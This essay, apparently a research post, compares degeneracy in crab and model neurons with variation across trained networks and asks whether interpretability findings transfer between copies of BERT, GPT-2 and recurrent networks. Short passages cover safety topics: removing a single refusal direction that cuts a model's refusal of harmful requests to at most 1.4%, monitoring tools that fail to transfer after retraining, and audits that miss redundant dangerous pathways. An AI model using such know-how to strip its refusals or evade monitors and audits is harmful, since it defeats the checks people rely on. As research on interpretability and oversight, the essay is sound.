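In simulations, researchers know every conductance, so they can check what a perturbation reveals. In *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior*, Alonso and Marder (2019) built 1,000 model neurons that burst about once per second and selected six with visibly different combinations of currents. Their conductances differed by up to a factor of three. Alonso and Marder then reduced each type of current in steps until it was gone.

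When one calcium conductance was reduced by 30%, three of the six neurons still burst, at different frequencies, while the other three fired continuously. Removing it completely left five firing continuously and one bursting slowly. However, removing the potassium current that resets the voltage after each impulse had virtually the same effect on all six. A researcher who had tried only that perturbation might have concluded that the neurons worked the same way. Alonso and Marder chose these six for their differences, so the results show that similar neurons can respond differently, but not how often they do.

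Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, studied a much larger set of 7,690 model circuits. Each had two neurons that inhibited each other and fired in alternation, half a cycle apart. The researchers changed one conductance in one neuron in 15 steps, either down to zero or up to twice its normal value, and calculated a stability score:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} p_i$$

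Here $p_i$ is 1 if the timing between the neurons is the same as before the change, and 0 if the circuit has stopped working. A circuit that keeps its timing throughout scores 1.

These scores depended on hidden properties of the circuit. For instance, the H current helps a neuron recover from inhibition, and circuits tended to tolerate its loss poorly when the altered neuron received strong inhibition. A low score for that perturbation is therefore a clue that an unmeasured synapse is strong. But these clues are easy to misread. When a perturbation silenced a neuron, it was usually the one the researchers had not altered, so a circuit may not fail where it was changed. Different changes can also have similar effects. Circuits that tolerated an increase in one potassium current also tended to tolerate a decrease in a slow calcium current, probably because the two currents act on similar timescales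 in opposite directions.

Some responses to perturbation are shared by circuits with different parameters. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, all 100 pyloric models were more sensitive to channel changes than to synaptic changes, although they differed in how much change they could tolerate.

This result may arise partly because each trial altered almost four times as many conductances when it targeted channels as when it targeted synapses. A smaller check that altered two conductances at a time suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In one model, the rhythm survived 49% to 58% of the changes to pairs of channel conductances, compared with 62% to 94% of the changes to pairs of synapses. The ranking could be different in a circuit that relies on excitation, because all the synapses in these models are inhibitory.

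### Different parameters, same sequence of failures

Circuits with different parameters can fail in the same way, so a matching pattern of failure does not prove that their parameters match. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026) showed this for a model neuron. They simulated 500 combinations of sodium, potassium and chloride conductances at 20 concentrations of external potassium, which rises during epileptic seizures. They classified the neuron's activity by how its bursts began and ended. A change from one type of activity to another is called a bifurcation.

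Cafaro and colleagues followed nine of the conductance combinations as the potassium concentration rose. Four went through the same sequence of activity types, and another two shared a second sequence. Two more began alike and then diverged, and one stayed silent throughout. Neurons with different conductances can therefore go through the same sequence of activity types as they fail.

Even in the matching groups, where the failures occurred in the same order, they occurred at different potassium concentrations. A researcher who recorded only the order would have missed this difference. For trained networks, it would similarly help to record how strong a perturbation makes each network fail, as well as what the failure looks like.

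### Equally accurate networks on unusual inputs

Unusual inputs can also expose differences between trained networks. In a 2020 experiment, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

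On ordinary test sentences, the 100 copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs in which the subject and object swap places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although the two sentences contain the same words. A network that relied only on shared words would get every such pair wrong, but it could still do well on ordinary examples, where shared words are often a good guide.

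This large difference in behavior could come from a small difference in mechanism. Two copies might both detect shared words and word order but weight the two signals differently. If the signals nearly balance, a small difference in weighting could reverse the answer on almost every swapped pair. The copies would then resemble the neurons that fail in the same order at different thresholds. Determining whether this is the case would require intervening on the activations.

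In the recurrent networks that Huang and colleagues trained, larger size and simpler connections reduced how much the networks differed on unfamiliar inputs. Ablation can also reveal differences, as it did in McCann's bracket-matching networks.

For indirect-object identification (IOI), researchers could easily test the five retrained copies of GPT-2 small on unusual inputs, such as the prompts with an extra mention of "Mary", on which the original makes many more mistakes than usual. Very different error rates would suggest that the copies do not all weight the evidence the same way. Similar error rates would be weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, especially if the copies failed on different prompts.

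### Inputs, activations and weights

Researchers can perturb a trained network's inputs, its activations or its weights, and each kind of perturbation can separate different explanations.

| What changes | What it can distinguish | What it may leave unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | rules that agree only on ordinary inputs | different steps that always give the same output |
| Activations | different intermediate results, or different reliance on a component | whether the network normally works as it does after the intervention |
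| Weights | how easily a network breaks, or what it learns from more training | whether the cause is a different mechanism or only a different scale of weights |

Unlike ablation and interchange interventions, changing the inputs requires no access to the inside of the network. It can distinguish the two possible rules for IOI, but distinguishing two networks that add three numbers in different orders requires an interchange intervention. Ablation instead measures how well the network performs without a component, and the result may depend on backup components that are otherwise inactive.

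Changing the weights is the closest equivalent to heating a crab's ganglion, because it can affect every part of the network at once. But it can also produce false differences. For example, a ReLU unit with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1 computes exactly the same function as one with an input weight of 10 and an output weight of 0.1. Adding 0.1 to both output weights raises the first unit's output by 10% but doubles the second's. Raising both output weights by 10% instead would affect both units equally.

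Fine-tuning has the same problem. For positive inputs, each unit multiplies its input by $ab$, where $a$ is the input weight and $b$ the output weight. A small step of plain gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $b$ and $b$ in proportion to $a$, so the product changes in proportion to

$$a^2 + b^2$$

This is 2 for the first unit and about 100 for the second. The second unit would learn about 50 times faster at first, even though the two computed the same function before training. Two networks that respond differently to fine-tuning may differ only in how their weights are scaled, so researchers should put the weights on a common scale before comparing them. Crab physiologists do not face this problem, because a conductance of 10 nanosiemens means the same thing in every animal.

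### How strong a perturbation should be

A strong enough perturbation will break any circuit, and the differences it exposes may have nothing to do with normal operation. Two crabs whose rhythms fail differently at 31°C may have pacemakers that work similarly at 11°C. A circuit's mechanism can also change before its output does. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built several pyloric models that kept their rhythm over a range of temperatures, and found that the contributions of individual currents could shift smoothly as the temperature changed. The way a rhythm fails may therefore show how the circuit works when hot, but not necessarily how it works when cool.

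Ablations of language models carry a similar risk. Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers a combination of activations that no real text would produce. If two networks then respond differently, they may differ in how they handle meaningless activations rather than in how they solve the task. Interchange interventions reduce this risk by using activations from real prompts, but the resulting combination may still never occur naturally.

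Increasing the perturbation gradually makes the results easier to interpret, because a difference that appears after a small change is more likely to matter in normal operation. The 30% reduction that separated Alonso and Marder's six model neurons, for example, is small compared with the two- to sixfold variation between living crabs. For trained networks, researchers could start with inputs close to the ordinary ones and activations within their usual range, then record how large the perturbation is when two networks first differ by more than repeated tests of one network do.

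How far perturbed inputs should depart from normal ones depends on what the interpretation is for. An explanation of how a model completes ordinary sentences doesn't have to cover strings of random tokens, but a tool that monitors a model for dangerous behavior may have to work on them, because an attacker can choose inputs that ordinary users would never write.

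## Does degeneracy block the transfer of interpretations?

The results from neuroscience suggest an argument against generalizing from one trained network to another:

1. Many different internal solutions produce the same behavior.
2. Training reaches a wide spread of these solutions.
3. The solutions differ at the level of detail at which researchers state their interpretations.
4. No cheap test reveals which solution a new network has.

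If all four premises are true, an interpretation of one network gives little reason to expect the same mechanism in another. The lobster simulations support only the first premise, because they show which circuits could work, not which ones animals or training runs tend to produce.

The number of possible solutions matters less than how often training reaches each of them. If a share $p_i$ of training runs end in solution $i$, the chance that two random runs have the same solution is

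$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If ten solutions are equally common, the chance that two training runs reach the same one is 10%. If one of the ten accounts for 91% of runs and the others for 1% each, the chance is about 83%. Real cases can lie in between. He and colleagues counted the units that carry a running result in 30 recurrent networks, and the count is the same in 216 of the 435 possible pairs. Someone who measured one network and assumed the same number for another would be right about half the time.

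### Which solutions training finds

Many solutions very likely exist. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests that this is one reason neural networks learn so well, since a good solution is easier to find when there are many. But training may never reach some of these solutions.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 networks to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals, with a cue selecting which one. They used ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 networks learned the same kind of solution, in which each cue has a line of fixed points and the network's state moves along that line as the total changes.

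To look for other solutions, they trained further networks with a penalty for resembling the first:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda S$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $S$ measures how well a linear map can predict the first network's activity from the new network's. $S$ excludes the part of the activity that drives the output, which has to be similar if both networks do the task. The penalized networks also solved the task, but with oscillations instead of lines of fixed points. Ordinary training had not found this solution in 40 attempts. Many solutions to this task do exist, but the premise that training reaches a wide range of them appears to be false.

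Other tasks produce more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorts 400 networks trained to reproduce time intervals into several types of solution. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss function. The 2021 study also found large quantitative differences between networks trained on the task with two signals. Such differences can exist even when all the networks have lines of fixed points.

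There is also a theoretical reason to expect less variety on hard tasks. In 2024, Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that for a network of a given size, a harder task leaves fewer solutions, so any two of them are more likely to be similar. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of it. Suppose that linear maps (plus a constant) turn one network's activations into another's at two successive layers. Then the share of units in the earlier layer that have an exact counterpart in the other network, up to scaling, is at least

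$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of nonlinear units there with which a network of this design could do the task equally well. The proof for ReLU units relies on the bend in a unit's response where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove that bend, so the bends in the two networks have to line up. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that for small enough networks and hard enough tasks, a linear match at the last layer spreads back to the earlier ones.

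This guarantee is strong only for networks with little spare capacity. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 40, the guarantee covers only 40 of them. It also doesn't apply to steps without a nonlinearity, so two networks could add three numbers in different orders. GPT-2 small has far more heads than it needs for indirect-object identification (IOI), which is a small part of the hard task of predicting text. Measurements also suggest that language models are far from the ideal case, since Gurnee and colleagues found a close counterpart in every run for only about 1% to 4% of neurons.

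Even a small number of solutions could differ greatly from one another. Paclet and Duprat argue that a few very different solutions are more degenerate than many nearly identical ones. Researchers should therefore measure how much the solutions differ for each task and training recipe. Bali and colleagues found, for example, that even changing the optimizer can make attention heads more consistent across seeds.

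### When the difference matters to the interpretation

The argument also assumes that the solutions differ in whatever the interpretation describes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biological mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that no single level is the correct one. For example, a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explanation describes how ion channels produce that firing. They recommend judging a description by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

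For IOI, whether an interpretation transfers depends on how specifically it identifies the heads. In the five retrained copies of GPT-2 small, the smallest sets of heads that carry the answer (written as layer.head) are 8.4 and 10.10; 8.0 and 10.7; 8.7 and 10.5; 8.6 and 10.0; and 8.7 and 9.0. No two copies have the same pair, so an interpretation that names both heads in one copy doesn't transfer to any of the others. But a description of the pair as one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10 fits all five copies.

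A difference in layer is also weak evidence of a different mechanism. *Start Making Sense(s)* compares shifts in the layer where the key heads for ambiguous words appear to the lobster simulations, but the heads may perform the same steps one layer later. The lobster networks differed in the strengths of their connections, and a change of layer is not evidence of that kind of difference.

Some coarse claims hold even across model families. Researchers tested whether a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in the residual stream. They obtained candidate directions by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Five instruction-tuned models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests before one such direction was removed, and at most 1.4% afterward. Adding one made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless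 requests. Each model has its own activation space, so researchers can't just copy the direction from one to another, but they can transfer the claim that such a direction exists and the procedure for finding it. The claim doesn't cover how a model recognizes a harmful request, which could differ among the five.

A coarse claim is not enough for some purposes. For example, a monitoring tool might read a single SAE feature. Shi and colleagues note that if a feature has no counterpart in other training runs, its description may not transfer to them. A developer who retrains the model would then have to find a new feature to monitor, even if both models follow the same general algorithm.

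### Checking a new network

The premise that no easy test exists is the weakest of the four, at least for people who have a network's weights. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise. They know the strength of every connection and can change it. They can also return to exactly the same network later or send it to a colleague.

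When He and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on IOI and two other tasks, checking a proposed circuit took much less work than finding one. They needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each circuit claim they certified, and about 340,000 for all 220. Finding and roughly measuring the candidate sets of heads had taken about 8 million interventions, more than twenty times as many, although each of these took less computation because they reused stored activations.

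An interpretation of another network can also narrow the search. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, but only 288 of them combine a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. Researchers with a sixth retrained copy could test those 288 first. If none worked, they would have lost little time and could search the rest.

Negative claims take more interventions to establish than positive ones. He and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 interventions to show that no pair of heads was sufficient in a model. Testing a full circuit diagram, with a role for each head and the connections between them, also takes much more human work than counting heads. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its answers can't run any of these tests.

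When it is impractical to intervene on every network, recordings of activity on ordinary inputs may still help identify which networks to test first. In the 2021 study of 400 networks, activity on the training inputs partly predicted the type of solution, including how the network behaved beyond those inputs. Because the prediction was only partial, such recordings would not replace interventions.

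### Where brains and trained networks differ

Living circuits regulate themselves, as the self-adjusting model neuron of Alonso, Rue and Marder does. Such regulation can produce different parameters in different animals while keeping those parameters in a workable relationship. A claim about the relationship can then transfer between animals even though the individual values do not.

A trained network has no equivalent once training ends. Backup heads can take over after an ablation, but the weights stay the same. This makes experiments easier to interpret, because the network does not adapt between tests and a finding remains valid as long as the weights are unchanged. But it also means nothing brings separately trained copies back toward a common target. Training corrects only the differences that affect the loss on its data. For instance, the 100 copies of BERT that did equally well on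 ordinary sentences kept their very different error rates on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

Other differences suggest that transfer should be easier between networks than between animals. Retrained copies share an architecture, an objective and a collection of training text, while wild crabs differ in genes, age and experience. However, GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, compared with 31 in the pyloric model that Gonçalves and colleagues used, so copies of GPT-2 small can differ in many more ways.

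It is also easier to match parts between two crabs than between two neural networks. Every healthy crab has an LP neuron, but researchers have to establish whether every GPT-2 copy has a Name Mover Head.

Some of these differences are reasons to expect more variation in trained networks than in crabs, and others are reasons to expect less. No one knows how to weigh them, so the two- to sixfold variation in crab conductances can't serve as an estimate of how much trained networks vary.

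### Peculiar or spurious?

An interpretation that fails in other networks may be true only of the network where researchers found it, or it may be false even there, perhaps because it depends on a small sample of prompts or on the settings of the search method. An interpretation that is true of only one network is still a good result in what Trott calls idiographic research, which describes individual cases, as opposed to nomothetic research, which looks for generalizations.

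Bali and colleagues blur this distinction when they warn that circuits no one has checked across seeds "risk being stochastic artifacts rather than robust accounts of a model's intrinsic mechanisms". The warning is reasonable if "a model" means a training recipe, because the form of a circuit found in one run may depend on the seed. But it is mistaken about a particular trained network, which can have real properties that arose by chance in training. For example, the third head that OpenAI's GPT-2 small needs for IOI is not an artifact, because no pair of that model's heads is enough, even though a pair is enough in each retrained copy.

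Bali and colleagues compared attention heads across runs, so their results are evidence about how widely a circuit recurs. They did not test whether any published circuit misdescribed the network it came from. To test that, researchers have to repeat the analysis on the same network and intervene on the components it identifies.

Repeated analyses can agree closely. In *Certified Circuits*, 40 runs of one method on an image classifier produced circuits with a pairwise overlap above 0.95 for the same class of image, even for the ten least stable of 100 classes. But agreement does not make a circuit correct, since a method that always returned the same ten heads would also produce perfect agreement. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for breaking a network into parts was less consistent across its own random seeds than a standard alternative, but the paper argues that faithfulness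 to the network's mechanism is closer to the real goal. The researchers had an obvious reason to prefer that conclusion, but it is right. A method with the same bias each time can even produce the same spurious result in every network.

Bali and colleagues also discuss a model trained on data about a disease. They argue that a circuit in this model should not count as an explanation of the disease unless it recurs across seeds, because it might have nothing to do with the biology. But saying that the circuit explains the disease is a claim about the disease, not the network, and recurrence across seeds would not establish it either. If most patients with the disease were scanned at one hospital, every run might learn to recognize that hospital's scanner, and only new data or a biological experiment could reveal the mistake.

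The rhythm-switching study also recommends repeated training runs, to separate robust features from "run-specific artifacts". This suits its aim of learning how circuits in general might switch rhythms. The relative independence of the units that produce the slow theta rhythm largely persisted across retraining, so it is more likely to reflect a general principle than the features that varied.

An auditor who wants to know whether a particular model contains a hidden mechanism needs an interpretation that is true of that model's weights, whether or not another seed would have produced the same circuit. All the copies of a model that a company deploys have the same weights, so one audit covers them all. If the company changes the weights, the audit no longer applies unless there is separate evidence that the finding transfers.

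But degeneracy within the network is a problem for the auditor. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time when the model reasons step by step. An auditor who disabled one such pathway and saw no change might wrongly conclude that it did nothing. An auditor who removed a dangerous mechanism might leave a second copy in place.

Researchers can also accumulate findings that are specific to one network. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, researchers at different institutions know that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars. They can build on thousands of such findings because they all study the same network. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a single animal because they soon lose access to its neurons.

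### How to state a claim about transfer

To make a claim about transfer testable, researchers need to specify the level of description, the reference class of networks, the test each network must pass, the threshold for passing, and how they will sample the networks. The claim "GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is universal," for example, includes none of these details.

Sampling matters because researchers can never train every possible run. Suppose that a share $p$ of the runs in the reference class would pass the test. If $n$ runs are drawn at random, the chance that they all pass is $p^n$. When all of them do pass, the 95% lower confidence bound on $p$ is the value for which this chance is 5%:

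$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs tested, all passing | Lower bound on the share that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

A claim could therefore pass in five runs in a row and still fail in almost half of all runs. Interpretability studies usually examine a single network, which guarantees almost nothing about others. The bound drops to 0.34 if only four of five runs pass, and to 0.19 if only three pass.

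The same formula applies to claims that something does not happen. Chughtai and colleagues found that none of their 50 networks trained on $S_5$, the group of permutations of five objects, learned the group's six-dimensional representation. The formula gives 95% confidence that at most 6% of training runs with the same setup would learn it.

The bound holds only if researchers choose the claim before seeing the results, keep the runs that fail, and use a test that classifies each network correctly. Most importantly, it covers only the training recipe that produced the runs. Only the seed varies at random in such a sample, so even a thousand runs of a small model provide no evidence about what changes with size. To extend the claim to larger models, researchers need to test them or have a separate reason to think that size doesn't matter.

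### The claim for indirect-object identification

The three heads that carry the IOI answer in OpenAI's GPT-2 small suggest a prediction for the five retrained copies:

| Part of the claim | Choice |
|---|---|
| Level | how many heads carry the answer at the last token |
| Reference class | all runs of Stanford's GPT-2 small recipe |
| Test | swap the outputs of a set of heads between prompts that differ in the repeated name |
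| Threshold | some set of at most three heads switches the answer more than 90% of the time |
| Sample | the five published runs |

In each of the five copies, the best set of three heads switches the answer at least 99% of the time, so all five pass comfortably and the bound is 0.55. If 24 more runs all passed, the bound would rise to 0.90.

A stronger claim is that two heads are enough. All five copies pass this test too, but the evidence is weaker. The number two came from these same runs, so they can't test it independently. Two of the copies also barely pass the threshold of 0.9, with scores of 0.905 and 0.907. Each score comes from 2,048 pairs of prompts and has a standard error of about 0.0065, so either copy could fail on new prompts.

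The two-head claim also fails outside the reference class, which more runs of Stanford's recipe could not have revealed. OpenAI's original model has the same architecture but no sufficient pair of heads. He et al. also ruled out every pair in four instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 3 billion parameters, one from the SmolLM2 family and three from Qwen2.5.

Neither claim covers the interpretation most people have in mind, in which the network detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name. Testing that interpretation would require intervening on each step, with thresholds set on OpenAI's model before applying them to the copies. The Pythia results suggest that these steps might transfer even where the number of heads does not, but no one has yet run this test on the five copies.
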